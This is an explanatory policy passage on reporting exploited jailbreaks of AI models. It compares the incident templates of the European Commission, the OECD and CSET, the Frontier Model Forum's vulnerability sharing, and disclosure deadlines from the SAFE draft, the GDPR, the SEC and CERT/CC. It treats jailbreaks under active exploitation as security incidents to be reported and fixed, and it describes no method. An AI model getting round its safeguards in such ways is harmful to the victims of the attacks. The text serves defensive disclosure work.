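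Developers can use the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share vulnerabilities they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely to exchange jailbreak data and fixes, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars. They also ask for public information on how much members use it. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether, or how quickly, a member that discovers an exploited jailbreak warns the others. Warnings shared only within the Forum also won't reach developers outside it.

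### What a first report should contain

Sidhu and colleagues compare the reporting templates of the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The Commission's template is the easiest to combine with a short deadline, because reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in the final report. With the OECD and CSET templates, they provide much more information about causes from the start.

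Sidhu and colleagues suggest some other facts could also wait, such as the number of users harmed and whether the harm is reversible. But they warn that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. Requiring a few facts, especially dates, would help. The Commission asks when the incident started, when it ended and when the developer detected it, which is enough to calculate how long detection took.

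The template needs clearer definitions, though. The "end" could mean when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped, which could be weeks later. Sidhu and colleagues describe a way to handle uncertain dates by marking each as known, estimated or unknown. That would let a developer report an initial date on the first day without claiming to be sure of it.

The Commission's template focuses on harm to users, while the OECD's covers a wider range of people and organizations. The OECD's approach is better suited to exploited jailbreaks, because their victims may never have used the model.

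### Which proposals justify their numbers

| Proposal | Time limit | Reason given for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House demand | "Immediately" | General intolerance of delay |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, as described by Hoefer | None mentioned | Not applicable |
| SAFE draft | 72 hours, 4 business days, then 14, 30 and 90 days | None in the Linux Foundation's announcement |
| GovAI's seven recommendations | None | Not applicable |
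| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | "Reasonable time to fix" | Balance between fixing and publishing |
| FLARE-AI | None of its own | Not applicable |
| Frontier Model Forum sharing | None known | Not applicable |

Only the SAFE draft sets specific deadlines, and several match existing rules. The GDPR allows 72 hours, the SEC allows four business days, and some state breach laws allow 30 days. Companies could therefore reuse procedures they already have. But those rules were designed for stolen data and news that matters to investors, so the match doesn't show that the same deadlines suit an attack in progress.

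CERT/CC's usual 45-day wait before publication might also apply to a jailbreak it receives through FLARE-AI. CERT/CC should probably adjust that period for a jailbreak that attackers are already using, since customers of a hosted model have no update to install.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify how long the embargo should last, but they expect a clearinghouse to give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines for fixes. The clearinghouse's statistics on how long fixes take would help set those deadlines but would be of little use in setting a deadline for warning victims. That would require a record of when each developer detected an attack and when it first told someone who was in danger.
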